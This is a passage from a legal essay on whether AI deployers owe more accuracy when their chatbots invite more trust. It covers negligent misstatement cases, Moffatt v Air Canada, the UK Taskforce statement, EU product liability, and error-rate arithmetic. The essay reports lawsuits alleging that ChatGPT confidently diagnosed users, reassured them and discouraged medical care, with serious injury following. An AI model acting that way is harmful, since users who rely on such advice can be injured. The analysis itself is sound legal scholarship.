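The Lords also differed about where the duty comes from. Lord Devlin, whom *Banker's Liability for Negligent Reference* quotes, thought that a speaker has the responsibility only if he has "voluntarily accepted or undertaken" it. In a passage that Skrine's *Mind Your Words* reprints, Lord Morris said that a duty arises when others could reasonably rely on someone's judgment, skill or ability to make careful enquiries, and that person gives information to somebody who he knows or should know will rely on it. A company that labels its text box "experimental" could argue under Lord Devlin's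 test that it undertook no responsibility, but under Lord Morris's it could still owe a duty if it should have known that visitors would rely on the answers.

Heller won anyway. The agency's bank had asked for the reference "without responsibility" on Heller's part, and Heller had given it on those terms, as a free courtesy. Even Lord Devlin accepted that a person can't be undertaking a responsibility while denying that he is. The Lords therefore never had to decide whether Heller had been careless, and Campbell argues that it hadn't been. Their new rule was also strictly unnecessary to the result, though later courts followed it.

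Heller's disclaimer worked in unusually favourable circumstances. Two banks were dealing with each other on behalf of businesses, and both knew the terms before Heller said anything. Parliament later required businesses to show that such disclaimers were reasonable. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), the House of Lords refused to let a surveyor use one to avoid liability to the buyer of a modest house, who had relied on his report to her lender. An AI company that puts "without responsibility" in its terms of service can't count on the protection Heller received.

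Campbell's documents also show that when the agency's bank confirmed the reference in writing, it shortened "normal business engagements" to "business engagements", which removed one of the few signs of caution in what Heller had said. A deployer that puts a developer's model in a patient portal can lose a warning in the same way.

Judges soon disagreed about who had to take this sort of care. In *Mutual Life and Citizens' Assurance Company Ltd v Evatt*, an Australian appeal decided by the Privy Council in 1970, a man had asked an insurance company about the finances of an associated company, then invested in it and lost his money. The majority held that the insurer owed him no duty of care because such advice was not part of its business. Lords Reid and Morris, who had decided *Hedley Byrne*, dissented, and English judges have since tended to side with them. On the majority's view, a shoe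 shop whose chatbot gives unsolicited tax advice might owe nothing beyond honesty. The company behind a general assistant would find this defence harder to use, since answering questions is its business.

### Who may rely on a statement

American courts often follow section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1977. The section covers people who supply false information to guide others in their business transactions, and who do so in the course of business or with some other financial interest in the matter. They are liable for financial loss if they failed to take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating the information and the listener was justified in relying on it. The duty to take care in communicating matters for AI because a company might test its model thoroughly and still carelessly let it state guesses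 as facts.

The section then limits who can sue. As quoted in *Badische Corp. v. Caylor*, it covers only losses to people whom the speaker means to guide, or knows that the recipient means to guide, either individually or as part of a "limited group of persons". They must also have relied on the information in the transaction the speaker had in mind, or one much like it. The accountants in *Ultramares* would be more likely to be liable under this rule than under Cardozo's, since they knew that the importer would use the certificate to borrow money. But a stranger who found a copy of the balance sheet and used it to decide whether to buy the importer's shares still couldn't recover any losses from them.

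The leading English case on such strangers is the House of Lords' *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990). According to E-Law Resources' *Caparo Industries plc v Dickman*, Caparo bought shares in Fidelity, relying on accounts that showed a profit of £1.3 million. Fidelity had actually lost more than £400,000. Caparo sued the auditors and lost. The law required the audit so that the shareholders as a body could supervise the company, and the auditors had not prepared it to help anyone buy shares. As SuperLawGH notes, Lord Bridge accepted that investors were highly likely to rely on the accounts, but thought that foreseeing their reliance was not enough to create a duty. The claimant also needed a close enough relationship with the auditors, and imposing the duty had to be fair, just and reasonable.

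Under these limits, the owner of a specialised AI tax adviser with 2,000 subscribers could owe a duty of care for financial losses when the developer of a general assistant with a billion users doesn't. The tax adviser has a small, known group of users with a known purpose. The assistant's developer can foresee that some users will sign leases or sell shares because of its answers, but doesn't know which ones. Vastly more people rely on the assistant, so anyone who thinks the duty should grow with reliance will find this result backwards.

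The comparison with auditors is open to a good objection, however, because auditors write one report and can't tell who will read it, while a chatbot writes a new answer for one person. That person has often just explained what the answer is for, say by asking whether she will owe tax if she sells her late mother's house this year. Even a billion such conversations look more like separate telephone calls to Heller than like one set of accounts with a billion readers.

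The reply has a weak point, because the courts have asked what the speaker knew, and nobody at the company has read the user's question. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers that explains how English law is likely to apply to new technology, considered this in a draft statement in January 2026. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* reports its view that, to be liable, a developer will generally have to know that people are likely to act on the information for a known purpose. The developer of a general model would then be much less exposed than the developer of a bespoke product. But the Taskforce also thought that a developer could be liable to a group, such as the visitors to a website, even if it didn't know about a particular visitor or exactly what the chatbot had told them.

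Cardozo's concern about the size of the liability also remains. If one fault leads the assistant to give a million people the same wrong tax advice, each may have a small, definite loss, and their combined claims could bankrupt the company. The company can try to limit its liability in the contract users accept when they sign up. It has no contract with someone who reads the answer in a user's screenshot, but *Caparo* excludes that sort of reader. Nobody has a claim of this kind for the wider damage to shared knowledge that worries Wachter and colleagues.

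### An airline and its chatbot

The best-known decision about a chatbot's misstatement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024). On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Moffatt booked return flights from Vancouver to Toronto, then applied for the refund. Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel.

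Christopher Rivers, a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, treated this as a claim for negligent misrepresentation. He found in a single sentence that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was a consumer buying its service. He cited nothing about the chatbot's manner or what Air Canada had promised about it. An Air Canada employee had already admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", so there was little argument about whether the statement was untrue.

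Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from an agent, servant or representative, including a chatbot. Rivers took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and he thought it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or a fixed page.

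The finding of carelessness rests on very little evidence. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so Rivers had no tests or design decisions to assess. He had only a wrong answer, a web page that contradicted it, and an airline that couldn't explain the difference. That may be all anyone can expect in a dispute over a few hundred dollars, but a company that had tested its chatbot carefully and kept the results could have offered them as evidence of care.

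The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy, and Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found it there. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was inherently more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had no way of knowing which part was right. Rivers's reply seems right, because the chatbot had answered the question in full, including the deadline and the form, so the link looked like further reading. If a link were enough, a company could escape liability for any false answer by linking to a correct page that hardly anyone would open. The airline would have had a better argument if the chatbot had told Moffatt to confirm the policy before booking.

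The last element was loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full fare, and awarded the difference between the price of the tickets and their cost at the reduced rate. He put this at $650.88, although the two ticket prices in his decision add up to $10 more than the total he used. With interest and fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02.

The decision carries very little authority. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and there was no oral hearing. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision, and other judges don't have to follow it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for legal academics, Hedley (2024) called the ruling "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis.

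The Moffatt case may not even be about the sort of chatbot people now use. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman calls it a milestone in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Sookman, 2024), but sees it as a small step beyond earlier cases about automated tools programmed in advance. But Moffatt used the chatbot a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it may well have been repeating text that an Air Canada employee had written. It is easier to attribute a statement to a company if one of its employees wrote it.

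### What English lawyers expect of chatbots

The Taskforce published its final statement on 7 July 2026. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), they found no English authority on whether an AI can make a statement on a person's behalf, so their conclusions about chatbots are predictions.

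A business would probably be liable if it was negligent and either presented a chatbot as communicating on its behalf or stated or implied that what the chatbot says is true. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* gives the example of a business that presents the facilities on its website as authorised. A court would probably treat a chatbot's statements there as the business's own. By contrast, someone who simply passes on information as AI-generated, with no knowledge or belief about it, probably isn't responsible for its accuracy.

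The clinic would be responsible under the first rule, since it offers the adviser under its own name. The second rule protects a person who forwards a chatbot's answer to a friend and says where it came from. The company with the text box falls between these cases, because it says that the answers come from an AI but also chose the model and put it on the web. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes that a provider that labels its output and says nobody has reviewed it may still imply something about how it developed or tested the tool, or about the tool's accuracy. Calling a product a health assistant implies a good deal more about testing than calling it "experimental" does.

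General assistants fit these categories badly. Few users think that a chatbot's answer about their lease is the official view of the company that built it, and according to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce considers a developer unlikely to be "making a statement" to users. The claim against the developer would therefore depend mostly on how accurate its advertising and interface make the answers seem. If the chatbot is used for customer service, the claim would normally be against the business using it.

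Slaughter and May also report that the Taskforce would look for negligence in the careless acts that allowed a false answer, such as decisions in design, testing and deployment, rather than in the answer itself. This fits the idea that a duty of accuracy is a duty to take steps, and it requires much more evidence than Rivers had. A clinic that had tested its adviser on drug interactions, found few errors and set up a way to catch the rest might have a defence even against a patient who was given a wrong answer about them.

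The Taskforce's discussion of medical scans connects the duty to how easily people catch errors. As A&O Shearman describe it, the developer of a tool for radiologists may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, would be hard for radiologists to detect, and would cause harm. An NHS trust, which runs public hospitals, can face a stricter rule. It could be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool bought from another company even if it had taken all reasonable steps, though it could then ask the developer to contribute.

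Users have some responsibility too. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* explains that a court may reduce the damages if a user ignored warnings or failed to step in once errors appeared, but can't excuse the company entirely on that basis. A court is less likely to reduce the damages for someone using AI at home than for a business. This divides the work of checking roughly as it should, provided the company hasn't encouraged the user to skip it.

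Some of the incentives are less attractive. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (*New tech, old law part 2*, 2026) advise businesses to tell users that a chatbot runs on AI, that it may be inaccurate, and that its views are not those of the organisation. Such notices cost far less than better testing. The Taskforce also suggests that an application's developer may be more likely to take on a duty if it has issued updates to deal with risks. A&O Shearman find this surprising because it seems to penalise developers for making their products safer. They think the fear of claims from people harmed by an unrepaired product will usually outweigh that disincentive.

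None of this binds a court. Whittaker says in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, so judges will probably read this one with respect. Morgan (2026) wrote in *Who pays when AI gets it wrong?* on 1 September that English judgments about AI had mostly dealt with its effects on the legal process, such as invented citations, and that claims over the harm it causes would take time to reach a decision.

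### Whether reliance raises the standard

In the rules on misstatement, reliance mainly decides whether a claimant has a case. Once she has one, the standard is reasonable care, and neither section 552 nor the Lords in *Hedley Byrne* set a higher one for speakers who attract more trust. Rivers applied the same standard to the chatbot and the static web page. If the law went no further, it would support a duty that does not grow with trust and protects only people who reasonably relied on a statement.

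But how much care is reasonable depends on the case. In negligence cases generally, judges weigh how likely and how serious the harm is against the burden of preventing it. Suppose that two airlines use the same chatbot, and that the first airline's customers nearly always confirm a fare by telephone, while the second tells its customers that there is no need. The same error rate will cost the second airline's customers far more money because they rely on the chatbot more, so it would be reasonable to expect that airline to do more testing. Similarly, HSF Kramer report that the standard in the Taskforce's draft would depend partly on how a company presented the tool and its outputs.

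Advertising can also widen the range of subjects on which a company has to take care. *Chatbots duty of care*, an article in the barristers' magazine Counsel, suggests that a company that markets a chatbot as an "intelligent assistant" could be taking responsibility for information and advice of the level a human secretary would give. This argument concerns the scope of the duty and doesn't show that the company must make fewer errors on any one subject. A contract can require fewer errors. HSF Kramer notes that a developer who warrants a certain level of accuracy breaks the contract if the system falls short, however careful the developer was. The accuracy owed then rises with the accuracy promised, but only for a customer with the bargaining power to get the promise in writing.

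The law departs from the scaling claim in the museum case. A visitor who believes a date that is ten years off has lost nothing, so she can't sue for negligence, however boldly the museum presented its guide as an expert. The law also departs from the claim in the case of the text box and the blood thinner, because the special rules about assuming responsibility exist mainly to contain claims for lost money, and courts recognise duties to avoid bodily injury more readily. A British business also can't use a notice to exclude its liability for death or personal injury caused by its own negligence. The word "experimental" might help the company against a visitor who lost money on a bad share tip, but it would protect the company much less against one who ended up in hospital.

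## How claiming expertise raises the legal standard

In most negligence cases, judges ask what a reasonable person would have done. If the defendant claimed a special skill, they ask what a reasonably competent person with that skill would have done, which is usually a higher standard. Of the legal rules on care, this one is closest to the scaling claim. The clinic claims medical skill when it offers a health adviser under its own name, while the company with the text box claims no special skill.

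### The skill a person professes

The English rule comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). Doctors at a mental hospital gave John Bolam electroconvulsive therapy without giving him a muscle relaxant or holding him down, and the convulsions fractured his hip sockets. Doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions. The judge told the jury to apply the standard of the ordinary skilled person "exercising and professing to have that special skill". He added that a doctor who follows a practice accepted by a responsible body of doctors isn't negligent just because others would have acted differently. The jury found for the hospital.

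The standard depends on the skill people claim or the job they take on, not on their actual ability. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), the Court of Appeal held that a junior doctor in a unit for premature babies had to meet the standard of the post he was filling, although he was still learning. In *Phillips v William Whiteley* (1938), a woman developed an abscess after a jeweller pierced her ears. The judge held that the jeweller only had to be as careful about hygiene as a reasonable jeweller, not a surgeon, because he had not claimed a surgeon's skill.

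Under section 299A of the American *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, anyone who undertakes to provide services in a profession or trade must use the skill and knowledge that its members in good standing normally have in similar communities, unless that person claims to have more or less. A doctor who claims to be a heart specialist must meet the standard for heart specialists. Someone who makes clear that she has less skill than is normal in her profession need only use the skill she claimed.

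This rule, like the scaling claim, works in both directions. If the clinic tells patients that its adviser is as good as a specialist pharmacist, it raises the standard it has to meet. The company with the text box could try to lower its own standard by disclaiming any medical skill, but it would have to make its limits clear to the person it is serving. Putting the word "experimental" above a page of careful medical explanation probably doesn't do that.

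English judges are less willing to lower the standard. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, even towards the friend who was teaching her and knew she was inexperienced. This duty doesn't vary with the driver's skill, which makes sense on the road because pedestrians can't choose to meet only experienced drivers.

*Shakoor v Situ* (2001) concerned a man who claimed a different skill, traditional Chinese herbal medicine, which he practised in England. Shakoor consulted Situ about fatty lumps under the skin, for which orthodox medicine offered only surgery. Shakoor fell ill after nine doses of a herbal remedy. He later died of liver failure caused by an extremely rare reaction, and his widow sued.

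The judge did not hold Situ to the standard of an orthodox doctor, because Situ had never claimed to be one and his patient had chosen something else. But he expected Situ to do more than follow the habits of other herbalists, because Situ was practising alongside orthodox medicine. Patients who reacted badly would end up in hospital, and their doctors would report the cases in medical journals. Situ therefore had to check, himself or through a professional association, that the journals contained no report that should stop him prescribing the remedy. The claim failed because the reports then in print would not have stopped a careful practitioner. A company that calls its chatbot a "wellness companion" could likewise say it never offered a doctor's skill, but it would still have to find out whether hospitals were treating people who had followed that kind of advice.

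None of these cases requires a particular rate of accuracy. Competent doctors make some wrong diagnoses, and courts judge only whether they went about the work properly. Claiming a skill raises the standard, but a confident manner hardly affects it, so a doctor who sounds sure of himself owes his patients the same skill as a hesitant one. In the experiments described earlier, a doctor's title added little trust, while a long, well-argued conversation added a good deal. The law may therefore give most weight to the kind of invitation to trust that persuades people least.

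### A mushroom guide, a flight chart and a seal of approval

People also claim expertise in print, to readers they never meet. In 1988 two Americans relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Both became so ill that they needed liver transplants, and they sued Putnam, the book's American publisher. Putnam had bought copies from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited the text. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the readers. It held that product liability law covers physical things, not the ideas in a book. It also held that a publisher has no duty to check its books for accuracy, though it may choose to do so. The judges worried that a wider duty would discourage publishers from spreading ideas.

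Ten years earlier, the same court had been much stricter about a flight chart. In 1964 a Bonanza Air Lines plane hit high ground on its approach to Las Vegas, killing everyone aboard. The airline's insurer blamed the approach chart. A company called Jeppesen had made it by turning the government's figures into two drawings, one showing the approach from above and the other from the side. Every figure was correct, but the drawings appeared to share a scale when one covered 15 miles and the other three. In *Aetna Casualty & Surety v. Jeppesen* (1981), the Ninth Circuit treated the chart as a product and accepted that it was defective. The correct figures did not make up for the misleading drawings, because pilots used the chart for information they could take in at a glance.

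The judges in the mushroom case explained the difference by comparing the chart to a compass and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use one. They also suggested that software might count as a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed to produce.

In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corporation* (1969), Zayda Hanberry bought shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal, slipped on a vinyl floor, and alleged that the shoes were dangerously slippery on vinyl. Hearst, the magazine's owner, had neither made nor sold them, but the magazine told readers that it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were good ones. A California appeals court let her sue Hearst for negligent misrepresentation because Hearst, for its own profit, had presented itself as having special knowledge and encouraged shoppers to rely on the seal. The court refused to make Hearst liable without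 fault, as a manufacturer might be. It ruled before any trial, so it did not decide whether Hearst had been careless.

These results depended on the part each company had played. Jeppesen had made a tool for people to use while flying a plane, and Hearst had told shoppers that it had investigated the goods. Putnam had passed on other people's words, and the case left open what the book's writers owed their readers. Danger doesn't explain the results, since a bad mushroom guide can kill and a slippery shoe usually doesn't. The amount of trust doesn't explain them either, since an encyclopedia invites a great deal of trust and Putnam still owed its readers no duty to check the book.

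The clinic is in much the same position as Hearst, because putting its trusted name on another company's product implies that it has checked the product. A developer is less like Putnam, because the answers come from a model it trained rather than from an outside author. It is more like Jeppesen when a user is about to act on an answer, such as someone asking about two drugs with the packets in front of her. But the answer still consists of words, and an American developer can argue that the Constitution protects them as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide, treated the Character.AI chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. A claim over a false statement about a painkiller could be either kind.

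### When presentation helps to make a product defective

If a court treats a chatbot as a product, the maker may have to pay for harm from a defect even if it took all reasonable care. Deciding what counts as a defect is difficult. A kitchen knife that cuts fingers is working normally, but a toy knife that does so is defective because its packaging leads parents to expect something harmless. Under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, for example, judges ask how safe people generally are entitled to expect a product to be, and they consider its marketing, appearance and markings.

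The British rule currently does little for chatbot users. As Whittaker explains, strict liability applies only where AI is part of a physical product such as a robot, and pure software probably doesn't count as "goods". The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, is reviewing the rules, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026).

The European Union has removed this obstacle with Directive 2024/2853, which treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the company presents and labels the product, how people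 can be expected to use it, whether it keeps learning after release, and the particular needs of the people it is for. According to the preamble, the expectations that count are those of the public at large, not of the particular victim.

This is close to invited trust. A health adviser for elderly patients on several medicines should have to be safer than a chatbot that writes limericks, partly because of its intended users and partly because of how the company describes it. The directive also covers businesses that present themselves as a product's manufacturer by putting their own name or trade mark on it. A clinic that brands the adviser as its own in this way may be liable as if it had built it, and the developer may also be liable if its model was the faulty component.

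The directive, like the law of negligence, gives the museum's visitor no remedy, because it covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data.

A larger uncertainty is whether a false answer counts as a defect at all. According to the directive's preamble, information is not a product, so the rules shouldn't apply to the contents of an e-book. The EU's Court of Justice had already taken this approach in 2021, in *VI v KRONE-Verlag*. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who did so had a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is also just information. The patient's best reply is that a newspaper only carries advice somebody has written, whereas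 the software produces the advice itself, and the clinic offers it to give patients sound advice. It is too early to say whether that argument will succeed, but without it the directive would do little for patients whom a chatbot misinforms.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's government approved a bill in December 2025. A directive doesn't by itself allow one private party to sue another, so if a state misses the deadline, patients there have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

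### Lawsuits over medical advice from ChatGPT

Several people have asked US courts to treat ChatGPT's medical advice as the work of an unlicensed doctor. One of them, Florida pastor Scott Winters, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that Winters started using GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, in June 2024, mostly for everyday questions. When he asked in October why part of his thigh went numb, ChatGPT listed possible causes and told him to consult a healthcare provider. When he asked about the results of a prostate test in February 2025, he says, it asked whether the results were his own and offered to help with a treatment plan that included medication, without sending him to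 a doctor.

Winters alleges that ChatGPT then diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and wrote him a recovery plan. When he described dizzy spells, it encouraged him to rest in a recliner and suggested that he was far from a serious condition. It later told him that tenderness in his groin was "not something dangerous". On 13 July 2025, soon after that reply, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. According to the complaint, his doctors said his lack of movement had probably caused them.

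OpenAI responds that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. Reuters' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026) reports that the company's spokesperson also said treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind people's medical decisions oversimplifies a bigger problem. Winters wants damages and a court order that would make ChatGPT end conversations when a user needs immediate medical help. He also wants OpenAI to pause the rollout of ChatGPT Health, which gives advice based on users' medical records, until outside auditors have checked its safety.

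In the complaint's claim about warnings, Winters's lawyers compare OpenAI with "a reasonably prudent technology company", but elsewhere they compare it with a doctor. California forbids people without a licence from practising medicine or presenting themselves as practising it. If OpenAI broke that law and caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent, a court could presume that the company was careless, and OpenAI would have to prove otherwise. The lawyers make the same argument from a newer law on how AI systems may describe themselves, but that law took effect on 1 January 2026, more than five months after Winters went to hospital.

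OpenAI did not advertise GPT-4o as a doctor, so the claim that it held itself out as one rests mainly on how the model behaved. Winters's lawyers point to its confident assessments and its use of his medical history. If a court accepts this argument, the law will start to consider how an AI behaves as well as what it is called, and the duty will depend more on the trust the AI invites than it does now. OpenAI would presumably reply that it claimed less skill than a doctor, which section 299A allows, and that every user could see the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. But Winters alleges that the longer he talked to ChatGPT, the less often it told him to see a professional. If that is true, OpenAI was disclaiming medical skill less clearly when he was relying on the model most.

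Some parts of the complaint are weaker. The lawyers argue that ChatGPT was less safe than consumers would expect because it encouraged delusions during a mental health crisis, but that is not what they say happened to Winters. They also cite a test in which ChatGPT Health missed more than half of the high-risk emergencies. OpenAI launched that product in January 2026, so the result is only indirect evidence about the model Winters used the year before.

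David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, makes a similar claim about psychiatric care. He alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he disregarded his doctor, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (October 2026). He was hospitalized with mental health problems soon after he started consulting it. OpenAI had stated its general position in May, when the parents of a man who died of an overdose sued the company. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports that OpenAI said ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care" and that it had kept improving the model's responses in acute situations. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another suit, by parents who allege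 that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive.

Neither Winters's case nor Rosenthal's has reached trial, and their accounts remain allegations. Other cases may be decided first. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, most of which concern psychological harm. According to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, the suits all allege that GPT-4o is a defective product, as Winters does.

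### What a licence and a relationship add

There is a serious case against applying professional standards to chatbots at all. Doctors have special duties because the state has trained, examined and licensed them, and can stop them practising. They also accept particular people as patients, which commits them to asking about symptoms, examining the patient, keeping confidences and following up. People usually trust doctors because of these arrangements. On this view, a company doesn't take on a doctor's duties just because its product sounds like a doctor, and neither does a layperson who talks knowledgeably about medicine.

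The *Bolam* test also needs a profession to refer to. Whittaker notes that courts rely on expert witnesses and guidance from professional bodies to decide what competent professionals would do. Health chatbots have no such body. Using witnesses from AI companies could let the industry set its own standard, while doctors would be judging a system that can't physically examine a patient. English judges can reject a professional practice that has no logical basis, as the House of Lords held in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), but they must first know whose practice to examine.

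The argument about licences is the weaker half, because courts have applied professional standards to people without one. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a New York chiropractor with no licence to practise medicine treated a woman who then became paralysed. The state's highest court held that the missing licence did not in itself prove he was careless, but that he had to show the skill and care of people who practised lawfully because he had held himself out as qualified. Section 299A also covers trades, and many tradespeople have neither a licence nor a confidential relationship with their customers.

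A doctor's relationship with a patient creates some duties that have nothing to do with whether her statements are true. She may have to feel the patient's abdomen or call the next day. A company could make its chatbot far more accurate and still do neither, so holding the company to all of a doctor's duties might force it to stop the chatbot from answering health questions, including those it answers well. A court could instead require only that the chatbot be as reliable as the company claims on the subjects it offers to discuss.

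Neither argument helps the clinic much, because it already has licensed staff and patients of its own. Whittaker reports that professionals can be negligent if they choose an unsuitable model or fail to test its answers. They can also be negligent for not using AI where a competent colleague would have. So a clinic that withdrew a well-tested adviser only to avoid being sued over it might have to justify that decision to a patient the adviser would have warned.

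## How much accuracy a given level of trust requires

None of these legal rules sets an error rate for the clinic to aim for. If the clinic accepts that it owes its patients more accuracy than the company with the text box owes its visitors, it still has to decide whether to cut its errors from six in a hundred to five, or to one. Simple arithmetic gives a rough answer, but it depends a good deal on what the duty is for.

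### Limiting the harm

A wrong answer usually does harm only if the user accepts it. The expected harm per answer is therefore *e* × *a* × *L*, where *e* is the error rate, *a* is the share of wrong answers that users accept, and *L* is the average loss from accepting one. If a model gets 6% of questions wrong, users accept half of the wrong answers, and each one they accept costs £1,000, the expected harm is 0.06 × 0.5 × £1,000, or £30 per answer.

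To keep this harm from exceeding a ceiling, *H*, a company has to keep *e* at or below *H*/(*aL*). If users accept wrong answers twice as often, the company can allow only half as many of them.

The experiment with CORA, which showed physicians the passages behind its answers, gives two values for *a*. Physicians who started with the right answer switched to CORA's wrong one in 8% of decisions when no passage seemed to support it, and in 65.2% when one did. Suppose an 8% error rate is tolerable without apparent support. The harm per answer is then 0.08 × 0.08 × *L*, or 0.0064*L*. To do no more harm with apparent support, CORA would need an error rate of at most 0.0064/0.652, or just under 1%. This is about an eighth of 8% because physicians accept its errors about eight times as often.

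The figure of eight is very uncertain. Chanda and colleagues' confidence intervals for *a* are 47% to 83% with apparent support and 0% to 21% without it. Comparing the closest ends (47% and 21%) gives a factor of just over two, while comparing the furthest (83% and 0%) gives no upper limit. The experiment also does not show that the citations caused the difference.

Better causal evidence gives a smaller factor. When Jones and colleagues randomly assigned students to a conversation or a bare hint, 42% gave up a correct answer after a conversation and 17% after a hint. On those figures, a conversational adviser would have to make about two-fifths as many errors as one that gives only hints to do the same harm, so an 8% error rate would have to fall to about 3%. A feature that doesn't change *a*, the rate at which people accept wrong advice, calls for no extra accuracy. The doctor label tested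 by Shekar and colleagues may be such a feature.

Trust can tighten the limit only so far, because *a* can't exceed 100%. If it starts at 8%, it can grow by a factor of 12.5 at most. The loss has no such cap, and a hospital stay may be thousands of times worse than a wrong date for a painting. In dangerous subjects, the stakes will therefore usually matter more than the presentation.

### Counting the good that trust does

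A clinic could meet any limit on harm by making its adviser so unconvincing that nobody believed it, but then the adviser would be useless. Trust also makes people more likely to accept correct answers. Physicians who had started with a wrong answer adopted CORA's correct one 34% of the time without apparent support and 76.9% of the time with it.

To weigh the good against the harm, suppose that a user gains if she would have been wrong, the advice is right and she takes it. She loses if she would have been right, the advice is wrong and she takes it. The physicians were right 70.8% of the time unaided, and therefore wrong 29.2% of the time. If CORA is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the physician is, the chances with apparent support are:

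- Gain: (1 − *e*) × 0.292 × 0.769, or about 0.225 × (1 − *e*)
- Loss: *e* × 0.708 × 0.652, or about 0.462 × *e*

If a loss is as bad as a gain is good, the advice stops helping when losses equal gains. This happens when *e*/(1 − *e*) is about 0.49, so *e* is about 33%. For advice without apparent support, the same calculation, using 34% and 8%, gives about 64%. Unsupported advice could be wrong more often than right and still do some good because these physicians rejected nearly all of the wrong answers that lacked support.

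In medicine, a new mistake may well be worse than a missed correction. If it is ten times as bad, the break-even points fall to about 15% and 5%.

| Aim of the duty | Highest error rate without apparent support | Highest error rate with it | How many times stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold harm at a fixed level | 8% (chosen as the starting point) | 1% | 8 |
| Do more good than harm, if a loss equals a gain | 64% | 33% | 2 |
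| Do more good than harm, if a loss weighs ten times a gain | 15% | 5% | 3 |

The duty to do net good grows more slowly because apparent support also made physicians more than twice as likely to adopt a correct answer, which offsets some of the extra harm. Even if a loss weighs a thousand times as much as a gain, the standard becomes only about 3.6 times stricter. Two people can therefore accept the same data, agree that the duty grows with trust, and still disagree about how fast it grows. A health service that wants the best results for its patients as a whole will tend to prefer the net-good standard. But a patient the adviser misleads gains nothing from another patient's correct answer, so anyone who thinks the clinic owes the duty to each patient separately has reason to prefer a ceiling on harm.

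Breaking even is also a low bar, so the clinic can ask whether inviting more trust would improve on the adviser's current results. At its error rate of 6%, the figures from CORA imply about 93 corrections and 3.4 new mistakes per thousand questions without apparent support, compared with 211 corrections and 27.7 new mistakes with it. If a correction and a new mistake count equally, the extra trust roughly doubles the net benefit. If a new mistake counts ten times as much as a correction, the extra trust turns a net benefit into a net harm. At that weighting, the extra trust is worth inviting only if the error rate is below about 3%.

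These numbers illustrate the method and are not targets for a real clinic. Before getting advice, patients would be right less often than physicians, so the adviser would have more mistakes to correct, but patients would probably also catch fewer of the adviser's errors.

The calculation also wrongly assumes that CORA's errors are unrelated to the physician's. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 9% of the decisions where the physician was initially right and 20% of those where the physician was initially wrong, evidently because some questions were hard for both. This overlap leaves CORA fewer chances to correct physicians or mislead them. The chances to mislead fall more, so the calculation makes the advice look slightly worse than it was.

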